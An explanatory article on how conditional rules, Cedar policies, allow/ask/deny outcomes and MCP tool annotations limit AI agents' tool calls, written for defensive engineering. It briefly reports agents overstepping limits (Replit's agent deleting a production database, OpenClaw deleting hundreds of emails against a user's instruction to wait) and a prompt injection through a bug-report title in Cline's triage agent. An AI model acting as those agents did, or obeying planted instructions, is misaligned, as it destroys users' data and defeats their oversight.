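# Conditional Rules for AI Agents' Access to Tools

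## AI agents, tool calls and where a rule can stop them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, querying a database or paying a refund. Because a tool call can change records or move money, the people who deploy agents need a way to limit which calls take effect. Software can check each call against a conditional rule before the call runs, then allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person to decide.

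The test is possible because a language model cannot carry out operations itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and ordinary software carries out the operation. Whoever controls that software can put a check between the request and the operation.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to answer customers, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The host, the application that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, sends the model this message with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts, but the model never receives the tool's code. The model responds with a block that names the tool issue_refund and supplies an order number and an amount, $180. The host extracts these arguments,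 runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer to the customer, which ends the loop.

Often that code runs somewhere other than the host. To connect the two, many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Under MCP, the host opens a separate client, or connection, for each tool server. The client fetches the server's list of tools with a tools/list message and invokes a tool with a tools/call message. The tool server usually relies on other systems in turn. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists programming interfaces, databases, commercial online services and internal company systems among the resources behind it. The kettle refund would pass from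 the model to the host, through a client to the payment tool's server, and from there to the payment system that holds the money. An organisation may also insert a gateway, a relay between its agents and their tool servers, so that all this traffic passes through a single point.

Some tools bypass most of this path. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own machines, and the host normally receives the response after the operation has finished, so a check in the host's code comes too late to stop it. The developer's main control is choosing beforehand whether to enable the tool.

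### Where a check can sit

There are four candidate places along the route, and they differ mainly in how much information a check has to work with.

| Place | What a check can inspect | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the full conversation, every call the host passes on | Tools that the model's provider runs itself; the inner workings of remote tools |
| Gateway | Tool name, arguments and caller's identity, for many agents at once | Most of the conversation; calls that take another route |
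| Tool server | Arguments and credentials of calls to its own tools | The conversation; calls to other servers |
| Target system | The account in use and the exact record it touches | The task behind the call, unless the credentials carry it |

The Model Context Protocol gives the host a wide view by design. The full conversation stays with the host, while each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. A mail server therefore cannot detect that the agent opened the payroll file a minute ago, so the host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. However, the protocol's tools specification states only that there "should" always be a person able to deny a tool call, whereas servers "must" validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A host that never asks for approval goes against a recommendation but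 breaks no requirement.

The case for a gateway is mostly that it makes rules easier to administer. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells one, and it released rule-checking for it to all customers in March 2026. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Hadarean and Tristan concede that checks inside the agent's or the tool's code are harder to bypass than instructions to the model, but they object that such checks end up scattered over many tools and services, where nobody can audit them. Their gateway refuses every call that no rule permits, and it hides from the model any tool that the rules would always refuse. AWS is arguing for its own product, but the reasoning applies to any similar gateway, as does the limitation that the rules cover only traffic routed through it. MCP makes the gateway's work a little easier by letting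 a tool's author mark an argument, such as a region, for the client to copy into the header of the web request, where the gateway can read it without opening the body of the message.

Wherever the check runs, some of the facts it tests are more reliable than others. AWS illustrates this with a rule that permits bulk discounts only for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model writes the quantity. A rule can keep a model-written value within bounds but cannot establish that the value is right. For example, a $500 limit on refunds blocks a refund of $5,000 but allows a mistaken one of $400.

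The target system's own permissions are the last barrier. They are crude, but they hold when every earlier check has failed. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which held a business's live data. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to an over-broad configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. The same command would have failed from an account that could only read those resources.

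### Who acts, on what, and in which circumstances

Replit's error violated the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in 1975. It holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason, in the passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error, which can happen without an attacker.

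The principle is hard to apply to agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a user cannot list every necessary permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change while the agent works. A fixed set of permissions will therefore be too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others. One option is to make permissions depend on the details of each call.

That requires a vocabulary for the particulars. The usual one comes from a guide for US federal agencies, in which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, break every access request into four parts:

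- the subject, who or what makes the request;
- the operation, such as read, edit or delete;
- the object, meaning the file, record or system that the operation touches;
- the environment conditions, such as the time, the location or the current threat level.

Under the guide, the subject can be a "non-person entity", meaning software that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, and an agent fits that description. In the kettle case, the subject is the agent acting for the retailer, the operation is a refund, the object is an order with a price and a date, and the environment might be the time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

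Older systems used only part of this information. An access control list names the individuals who may use an object. Role-based access control, which spread because it was easier to manage centrally, attaches permissions to a role such as "refund clerk" and assigns people to roles. The number of roles can grow quickly when a policy depends on several things at once, a problem practitioners call "role explosion". If the retailer wanted different refund limits for three price bands, four regions and two shifts, it could need 24 roles, one per combination, and a fifth region would add six more.

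Attribute-based access control replaces roles with rules that test properties of the subject, the object and the environment when a request arrives. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse gets access once the right job title and department are on file, without any change to the rule. Hu and colleagues treat the two older methods as special cases in which the only attribute tested is identity or role. The extra attributes matter a good deal for agents, because an agent's role tends to stay the same throughout a session while the risk of its calls varies. However, a rule about departments or data sensitivity is only as reliable as the records it consults, so somebody has to keep those records accurate.

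The guide also separates the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. In an agent system, the decision point is the policy engine, software outside the model that checks each tool call against the rules. The enforcement point is whichever host, gateway or server blocks a forbidden call.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

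Telling an agent what not to do would be simpler, but the agent may not comply. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Messages from her phone did not stop it. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She stopped the deletions by killing the processes on that machine.

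The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, the agent software compresses the earlier part. Yue said her instruction was lost in that compression, but she was not certain. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

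On either explanation, the request to wait was text in the model's context, and it worked only while it stayed there and the model gave it enough weight. Nothing between the model and the mail server checked the delete calls. A rule in the host that held every deletion for confirmation would have survived the compaction because it would never have been part of the conversation. OpenClaw said afterwards that it had written the requirement into its memory as a hard rule, but a memory entry is also just text for the model to read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also concludes from the incident that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

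Instructions in the prompt can still help steer an agent's judgment, but they are a poor final safeguard. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the project works, and Wang and colleagues doubt that any mechanical rule can capture such judgments.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, to redirect the agent. This works because a language model receives its user's commands and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a case involving Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note on performance but contained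 an instruction to install a software package. Nothing screened the title for hostile text. After exploiting several further weaknesses, the attacker got the malicious package into an official release, and thousands of computers ended up running OpenClaw without their owners' consent. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the most exposed configuration, in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A policy engine with fixed rules does not prevent the injection, but it applies the same test to the resulting tool call whatever prompted the model to make it.

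### Allow, ask and deny

The test must produce a result that software can act on. Yan built a simple example with the three usual outcomes, a small proxy program that sits between an agent and an MCP tool server. The proxy forwards the call on "allow", blocks it on "deny", and asks the user and waits for an answer on "ask". When several rules match one call, a system also needs an order of precedence.

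Rules that ask a person before granting access predate AI agents. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* includes the term "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Asking is harder to place than allowing or refusing. Any point on the path can allow or refuse a call by itself, but asking requires a person who is present and has enough context to decide. The host usually has both the screen and the conversation. A tool server has to send its question back along the path. MCP permits this by letting the server answer a call with a request for further input and complete the call once the answer arrives. Even then, the outcome depends on the person's attention, which tends to decline as the prompts multiply.

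Controls like these are now standard in commercial products. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. They found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope, such as which folders or network addresses it can reach; 15 asked for approval of individual actions at runtime; and 14 supported written policies. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request. This last finding should be read narrowly, because Yan, writing in August 2026, describes deployed coding agents that combine permission rules with automated review, and names Claude Code's auto mode.

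The figure for written policies should be read with more caution. Wang and colleagues count a system if it includes at least one mechanism in a category, and their examples of written policy include plain-language files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the model reads along with the rest of its input. They compare relying on such a file to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Some of the 14 systems may therefore offer only what Yue had, an instruction with no check to enforce it.

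## How a conditional rule is written and evaluated

A policy engine can enforce a rule only if software can test every term in it. "Be careful with large refunds" can't be enforced, because nothing in a tool call determines which refunds are large. The online retailer could instead give its support agent this rule: the agent may look up orders and issue refunds under $100 without approval, refunds from $100 to $500 need a staff member's approval, and the engine refuses larger ones. The $180 refund for the broken kettle would then need approval.

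### The rule as an ordered list

Most programmers would write this as a chain of if-then-else branches:

```
if      tool is lookup_order                     then allow
else if tool is issue_refund and amount < 100    then allow
else if tool is issue_refund and amount <= 500   then ask
else                                                  deny
```

The engine checks the branches from top to bottom and stops at the first one whose condition is true. The "ask" branch needs no lower limit because the line above it already handles every refund under $100. This keeps the list short, but readers can't understand a line without reading the lines above it.

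Suppose someone swaps the two refund branches. A $40 refund now meets "amount <= 500" first and goes to a person, and the branch for small refunds never runs. That mistake wastes the reviewers' time but loses no money. A different layout is less forgiving. These three lines treat refunds exactly as the original list does:

```
if      tool is issue_refund and amount > 500    then deny
else if tool is issue_refund and amount >= 100   then ask
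else if tool is issue_refund                     then allow
```

If someone moves the last line to the top, the engine pays every refund at once, including one for $700.

### The same rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules. AWS developed it and uses it in AgentCore, the platform whose gateway checks tool calls. A rule in Cedar is called a policy, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides it into three parts. The effect is permit or forbid. The scope names the principal, action and resource, which are Cedar's terms for the subject, operation and object of a request. An optional condition, introduced by "when" or "unless", further limits when the policy applies.

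The gateway must turn a tool call into a Cedar request before it can test the call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, the tool's arguments go into a record named context.input, and the gateway is the resource. Because the gateway is the resource, an order to be refunded appears in AgentCore only as text among the arguments, so a policy cannot look up what the customer paid.

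With AgentCore's long names shortened, the refund rule looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"lookup_order", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

The engine tests each policy separately. It checks the scope and then, if the scope matches, the conditions, and it records true, false or error. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining the results:

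1. If any forbid policy is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

Step 1 is the "forbid overrides permit" principle, and step 3 is default deny. The order of the policies in the file does not affect the decision. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that the company proved all three properties using automated reasoning.

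Four calls show where the two versions agree. The tool delete_customer stands for any tool that no rule mentions.

| Tool call | Ordered list | Ordered list after the swap | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $40 | Allow | Ask | Allow: the permit for small refunds is true |
| Refund of $100 | Ask | Ask | Deny: no policy is true |
| Refund of $700 | Deny | Deny | Deny: the forbid is true |
| delete_customer | Deny | Deny | Deny: no policy is true |

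They differ on the $100 refund because Cedar has no "ask".

The forbid policy currently changes nothing, since a $700 refund would fail anyway for lack of a permit. But if someone adds another permit, say for refunds of up to $1,000 to the best customers, the forbid would still stop the $700 refund. Cedar's designers chose this principle so that an author can understand a forbid without knowing which permits exist now or will exist later.

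Because a forbid overrides a permit, it can block requests that the policy writer meant to allow. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid covers everything the permit covers, so no gold customer gets a refund. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* describes another mistake, which is to forbid amounts over $1,000 and expect smaller ones to go through. Without a permit, default deny refuses them all. Adding an "unless" clause to the forbid doesn't help, because the clause limits the ban without granting anything.

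Small errors in the text of a policy also matter, and AWS's own documentation contains several. Its introductory example sets a limit of "$500 or less" but tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Its longer example names the refund action after a target called RefundTarget, although the gateway registers that target as RefundTool. A wrong name in a permit blocks legitimate calls, so somebody soon complains, but a wrong name in a forbid blocks nothing and can stay hidden for a long time. AgentCore reduces this risk by checking policies against a schema generated from the gateway's list of tools.

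That schema also sets the type of each argument. A whole-number amount becomes a Cedar integer, while an amount with a fractional part becomes a decimal, which Cedar limits to four decimal places. No schema can establish the unit, so if the payment tool takes amounts in cents, "amount < 100" covers only refunds of less than a dollar.

### Choosing between ordered and unordered rules

Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* compares ordered and unordered rules, both of which the open-source policy engine supports, and finds neither better overall. Ordered rules make temporary overrides easy. To block access to the finance system during an incident, an administrator can add one "deny" line at the top without reading the rest. In an unordered system where allow rules override deny rules, the administrator would have to find and disable every rule that allows access.

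That objection is weak against Cedar, because one forbid rule without conditions blocks every tool. Urgent exceptions are harder to make in Cedar. To allow a single $700 refund, the retailer would have to edit the forbid rule, whereas in an ordered list it could just add a line at the top.

Unordered rules are much easier to combine than ordered ones. If finance and customer support each write a list, they can pool their rules and use the combining procedure to resolve any conflicts. There is no natural way to merge two ordered lists, because the rules in whichever list comes first override the other list's rules in every conflict. Long ordered lists are also hard to read, because to know what line 1,000 does, a reader has to know which of the 999 lines above it match the same calls.

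Speed should seldom decide the choice between ordered and unordered rules. An ordered engine can stop at the first match, but AWS says that Cedar, which is unordered, typically returns a decision in under a millisecond even with hundreds of policies. For a retailer with four rules and one author, the if-then-else chain is easier to follow. Once several departments maintain rules for dozens of tools, the unordered form is safer because nobody can change the meaning of a colleague's rule by moving a line.

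### Adding "ask" to an engine with two outcomes

Cedar's decision is always Allow or Deny, but it also returns diagnostics that list the policies behind the decision, which offer a partial workaround. The list contains the forbid policy for the $700 refund, but it is empty for the $100 refund because no policy evaluated to true. The host could use this difference to tell a forbidden call from one that merely lacks permission. However, the list is also empty for delete_customer, so a host that sent every call with an empty list to a person would give up default deny.

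A cleaner solution is a second tool. Suppose request_refund does nothing except place a refund in a queue for staff:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"request_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount >= 100 && context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

A $100 call to issue_refund still fails. The agent can then call request_refund, but a person must release the money through a system the agent cannot reach. Alternatively, the rule can test whether someone has already approved that refund, which requires looking up the earlier approval.

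AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a comparable design for US food assistance. One policy permits the agent to approve routine renewals when the household's income has not changed and a confidence score is at least 0.92. Another forbids it to approve any case in which income has changed. AWS describes this second policy as routing the case to a caseworker, but the policy can only refuse approval, so other software has to do the routing. AWS suggests either a workflow that pauses at a checkpoint or custom code that inspects each action. The policy that checks the confidence score would also need a correction before it could run, because it compares the score with a floating-point number, a type that Cedar lacks, as AWS's *Limitations* states.

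Other products have the same gap. Airia, a company that sells software for governing agents, offers if-then constraints on tools and their arguments. Its *Prevent Unrestricted Tool Access with Smart Agent Governance* describes only two actions: AUDIT, which logs a call, and BLOCK, which prevents it. AUDIT is no substitute for asking for approval, because a manager who reads the log learns about a $300 refund after the customer has the money.

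Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of controls for agents, shows how awkward it can be to add human approval as a third outcome. In the toolkit's tutorial, a rule's action is either "allow" or "deny". Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* therefore gives the rule for transferring funds the action "deny" and a message ending "requires human approval". A few lines of Python then search each refusal message for that phrase and, if they find it, send the call to a reviewer.

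This makes the outcome depend on wording that looks like a mere explanation. Microsoft points out that if someone deletes the phrase, "ask" becomes "deny", and nobody notices until a real transfer fails. The tutorial's previous chapter, Microsoft's *Conditional Policies*, inadvertently includes a message that the search would miss, which states that all agent actions in the production environment "require approval". The search could also wrongly send a permanent ban to reviewers if the ban's explanation happened to contain the phrase. A separate field for the outcome would avoid both problems.

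An "ask" rule must also specify what happens if nobody responds. Microsoft's example waits 300 seconds for a reviewer and then refuses the call. A developer can change the default to "allow", but Microsoft expects this to be rare, because a call that can safely run without an answer hardly needs review. An agent that runs on a schedule at night may have no reviewer available, in which case the default applies to every call that triggers an "ask" rule.

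### When a condition cannot be evaluated

A condition can also fail to produce an answer, because the model left out an argument or a record lacks the field that the rule tests. If the agent calls issue_refund without an amount, for example, the test "amount < 100" is neither true nor false. If the engine treats that result as false and moves on, the original if-then-else list ends at "deny". The alternative layout, which begins with the large refunds, ends at "allow" and sends the payment system a refund of unknown size. People who write ordered rules can guard against this by making every "allow" depend on a test being true.

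Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. In AWS's sample refund tool, the order number and amount are required, but the reason is optional. Suppose the retailer adds a forbid policy for refunds whose reason is "goodwill". If the model omits the reason, checking the condition produces an error. Cedar then skips the forbid, and the permit for small refunds allows a $40 refund. Cedar's guide to data types warns that after an error, a forbid "might unexpectedly fail to block access".

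Cedar's designers considered refusing every request for which any policy produced an error. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything when the 101st contained a mistake. A host application can still apply the stricter rule by reading the errors, all of which Cedar lists in its diagnostics, and refusing the call itself. The engine has no setting for this. Cedar's source code defines only one way of handling errors, named Skip, with a comment that the developers had debated others.

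Redpanda, a data-streaming company, uses the same language for its agent platform but handles errors in forbids differently. According to its *Manage Access Policies*, Redpanda refuses the request when a forbid produces an error. In both systems, a permit that produces an error grants nothing.

| What happens | Cedar's own engine | Redpanda |
|---|---|---|
| A permit produces an error | It grants nothing | It grants nothing |
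| A forbid produces an error | The engine ignores it, and another policy may allow the call | The platform refuses the call |

Redpanda's documentation also illustrates a drawback of its choice with a policy that forbids reading the settings of agents tagged "confidential". If the policy writer forgets to test first whether an agent has that tag, the policy fails on every untagged agent, and the platform blocks access to all of them. Cedar's designers feared much the same mass refusal.

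Both systems check for such mistakes before a policy takes effect. Redpanda rejects an unguarded tag test when the author saves it. If the author supplies a schema, Cedar's validator detects a condition that reads an optional value without checking that it exists. The author can repair the goodwill policy by testing "context.input has reason" first. If the retailer wants every refund to have a reason, it can forbid the call unless the argument is present.

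Validation cannot rule out errors that depend on the request. For example, a sum may exceed the range of a 64-bit integer, or the platform may be unable to determine the network address a call came from. When the address is unknown, Redpanda refuses the call if a forbid rule uses the address.

Redpanda has the better argument for tools that move money or delete data. Validation makes a sudden mass refusal less likely, and the retailer can correct a wrongly refused refund more easily than it can recover a wrongly paid one. A third policy engine, Cerbos, has moved in the same direction. Until August 2026, it logged a condition that produced an error and treated the rule as not matching (Olivier, 2026, *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*). The new release adds a strict mode, in which an error in a condition denies the affected action (Cerbos, 2026, release notes).

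### Agentao's layers of rules

Some systems treat "ask" as a full outcome from the start. One is Agentao, an open-source program for running agents on a user's own machine, which Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, described in August 2026. They define the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the running agent and P the policy. PROMPT means "ask". A rule consists of an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, its arguments and the state. The rule matches only if all three tests are true. In the refund example, the rule for the middle band would test for the name issue_refund and an amount from 100 to 500, accept any state and return PROMPT.

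These rules can use the state as well as the current call, whereas the refund policies in Cedar use only the current call. For example, a rule can depend on the mode the user has selected, such as "read-only" or "workspace-write", which is for editing files within one project.

Agentao arranges its rules in layers and works through them in a fixed order:

1. Built-in safety checks refuse calls that are unsafe under any policy.
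2. In read-only mode, Agentao refuses every tool that lacks a read-only label.
3. Restrictions for the current run can refuse a call but cannot allow one.
4. The host's own rules follow, and the first match decides.
5. The rules that belong to the selected mode follow, and again the first match decides.
6. If nothing has matched, the tool's own setting decides. Agentao asks if the tool requires confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

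The top three layers work like Cedar's forbids, since no rule further down can undo their refusals. The host's rules and the mode's rules are ordinary ordered lists, so a rule's position can change the outcome.

In the last layer, Agentao runs a recognised tool that no rule mentions unless someone has marked it as requiring confirmation. If the retailer installed delete_customer without that mark, and no rule for the current mode covered it, the agent could delete customers. Jin and colleagues describe their procedure as conservative, and Agentao does refuse malformed calls and tools it does not recognise, but it does not deny every call by default. The host can restore default deny by ending its own list with a rule that refuses everything, though the rules for the mode would then never apply.

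Jin and colleagues use case studies only to illustrate Agentao's design. They did not measure how accurately it enforces permissions or how much it slows an agent down. In one case study, a support agent may send a reply by itself if the call contains a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so the rule depends on the model's rating of its own work.

### When company and team policies disagree

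Larger organisations rarely have a single author for all their rules. Microsoft's tutorial imagines a security team that denies the tool send_email to every agent in the company. The customer support team allows it, because its agent exists to email customers. Both rules have a priority of 90. The toolkit offers four strategies for settling the conflict:

| Strategy | How it chooses | Decision on send_email |
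|---|---|---|
| DENY_OVERRIDES | Any denial wins | Deny |
| ALLOW_OVERRIDES | Any permission wins | Allow |
| PRIORITY_FIRST_MATCH | The highest priority wins, and the rule listed first wins a tie | Deny, because the security team's rule comes first |
| MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS | The rule with the narrowest scope wins | Allow |

DENY_OVERRIDES follows the same principle as Cedar and gives the security team a veto. PRIORITY_FIRST_MATCH has the same weakness as ordered lists, because reversing the two rules would allow the emails.

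ALLOW_OVERRIDES suits a company that governs by granting exceptions, but it works badly with permissive defaults. In Microsoft's example, both policies allow any tool they do not mention. The security team has no rule about writing files, while the support team forbids its agent to write them. If the company's default counts as a permission, it cancels the support team's ban.

MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS ranks rules by scope, which can be global, tenant, organization or agent, from broadest to narrowest. The support team's permission has tenant scope, so it overrides the global ban, but a ban with organization scope would override the permission. The strategy favours the people closest to the agent, who know its work best and are also most inconvenienced by a ban. It gives the company little protection unless the company controls who may write rules for a single agent.

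Microsoft calls the choice of how to resolve conflicting rules a business decision with no universally right answer. For example, if the finance department bans all agents from issuing refunds over $200, but the support team's rule allows refunds of up to $500 with a person's approval, DENY_OVERRIDES refuses a $300 refund, while MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS sends it to a person for approval.

Products also differ on whether "ask" outranks "allow". Suppose one rule allows issue_refund without conditions and another requires confirmation for refunds of $100 or more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a $100 refund goes to a person. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask, so the same refund would run without review. Docker's documentation recommends narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever confirmation is wanted. A company that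 moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software could lose its reviews without changing what any rule was meant to do.

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for maintaining cloud systems, follows Docker's order but adds exceptions. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes three scopes: global, a single custom agent, and a single conversation. Only an administrator can set global rules, and only global rules can use "deny" or "ask". Rules in the narrower scopes can add permissions but cannot override a global denial. However, any user can bypass a global "ask" rule by adding a permission for one conversation. In the agent's Autonomous mode, the software approves every "ask" automatically.

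A global denial is firmer, but it also has an exception. Administrators can install hooks, which are scripts or language-model judges that check a call before the access rules are applied. If a user-defined hook returns "allow", the call runs immediately, even if a global rule denies it. Microsoft limits the risk by letting only administrators of the agent create hooks and by logging every override. Built-in hooks cannot override a global denial. The exception is useful when a ban by tool name is too broad. For example, an administrator could ban all delete commands but let a script approve the removal of temporary test machines. But if the hook is a language model, its judgment can override a fixed prohibition, and a planted instruction that misleads the agent might also mislead the hook.

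In other systems, hooks can only tighten the rules. An Agentao plugin can refuse a call or turn "allow" into "ask", and according to Anthropic's documentation, a hook's "allow" in Claude Code does not override deny or ask rules.

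## Separating read-only from write operations

The commonest branch in a policy for agents lets reads run and holds or refuses writes. A read leaves the records as they were, so a mistaken one usually does little damage, although some reads expose sensitive data. The online retailer's agent could call lookup_order freely, while issue_refund and delete_customer would wait for a member of staff. The policy engine needs only one fact about each tool:

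```
if      tool is read-only    then allow
else                              ask
```

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, estimated the effect of such a rule by applying it to recordings of an agent doing simulated office and customer-service tasks. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have held 1,895 of 8,761 calls for confirmation, about one in five. But it would have interrupted 652 of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent succeeded.

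### Refusing every tool without a read-only label

Google's cloud computing business offers a stricter version, which refuses writes outright. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a complete deny rule, whose condition is a single expression:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The function getAttribute looks up the attribute tool.isReadOnly for the tool in the call. If the lookup finds nothing, the function returns its second argument, false. The rule refuses the call if the result equals false.

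| Label on the tool | Result of the lookup | Equal to false? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | true | No | The deny rule does not apply |
| Not read-only | false | Yes | Refuse |
| None | false, the default | Yes | Refuse |

A missing label may mean that the tool deletes databases, or only that its developer forgot to fill in a field. The rule cannot distinguish these cases, so it treats both as "not read-only". If the author changed the default to true, the rule would treat every unlabelled tool as read-only. Supplying a default also avoids the problem with Cedar's forbid rules, which the engine skips when they read a missing value.

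The sample rule applies to every user, and an administrator can attach it to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. Like a forbid policy in Cedar, it grants no access, so a read-only tool still needs permission from another policy. The rule works only for tools on Google Cloud's own MCP servers. This limits its use for a company with many suppliers, but it makes the read-only label more dependable, because Google both runs the tools and enforces the label.

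### Read, write and delete as categories

GitLab, a platform for hosting software projects, sorts its agents' tools into three categories. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature, "read" tools only retrieve or display information, "write" tools create or modify resources, and "delete" tools remove them. By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools are set to "ask", which requires approval first. The separate delete category therefore makes no difference until an administrator restricts it further, for example by denying delete tools and leaving write tools on "ask". GitLab hides denied tools from the agent.

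In GitLab, the agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, but a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". A new tool that nobody had classified would presumably run without asking the user for approval, whereas Google's rule would block it.

Microsoft builds the distinction into its tools. Its Azure SRE Agent has one tool for commands that read the state of a cloud system, RunAzCliReadCommands, and another for commands that change it, RunAzCliWriteCommands. It has a similar pair for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. An administrator can allow the read tool and put the write tool on "ask" by name, without consulting any label. Microsoft also lets rules match the text of a command. Its sample policy puts "kubectl apply", which changes a running system, on "ask" and denies "kubectl delete". Splitting a tool in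 two simplifies the rules but makes the developer's job harder, because the read tool's code has to reject any write command the model sends it.

### MCP's four annotations

An agent that uses tools from many suppliers needs a common way to mark them. Since March 2025, MCP has let suppliers attach optional labels, called annotations, to their tools. Four annotations describe a tool's behaviour, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* specifies what a client should assume when one is missing.

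| Annotation | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads | The tool can change its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive | It only adds things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it does have a further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | It can deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | Its domain is closed, like an agent's memory | true |

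The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that are not read-only. A tool without any labels counts as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

"Destructive" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, because its opposite is "additive". Paying a refund adds a payment and sending an email adds a message, so a careful developer could label either tool non-destructive, even though both actions are hard to undo. If the retailer required approval only for tools labeled destructive, the $180 refund for the kettle might go out unreviewed.

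The idempotent label matters when a host retries a call. Suppose the connection fails just after the agent calls issue_refund. The host cannot determine whether the refund went through, and a second call may pay the customer twice. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that the label can only mark a tool as safe to call repeatedly. It does not provide a reference number that a payment system could use to recognise the second request as a repeat.

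### Why a client should not trust every label

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, states that clients "MUST" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, because a malicious server could label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. When reviewers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked how a client could use an annotation it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. According to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

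A client that wrongly treats a tool as destructive only makes the user answer an unnecessary question. Wrongly treating a tool as read-only is more serious, because nobody checks the call. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for self-extending agents that guards against this second error. The runtime calculates how reversible a tool is from the resources the tool can touch, such as files or code repositories. A tool's declaration may list its effects as harder to undo than the calculation suggests, but if it lists them as easier to undo, the system will not start.

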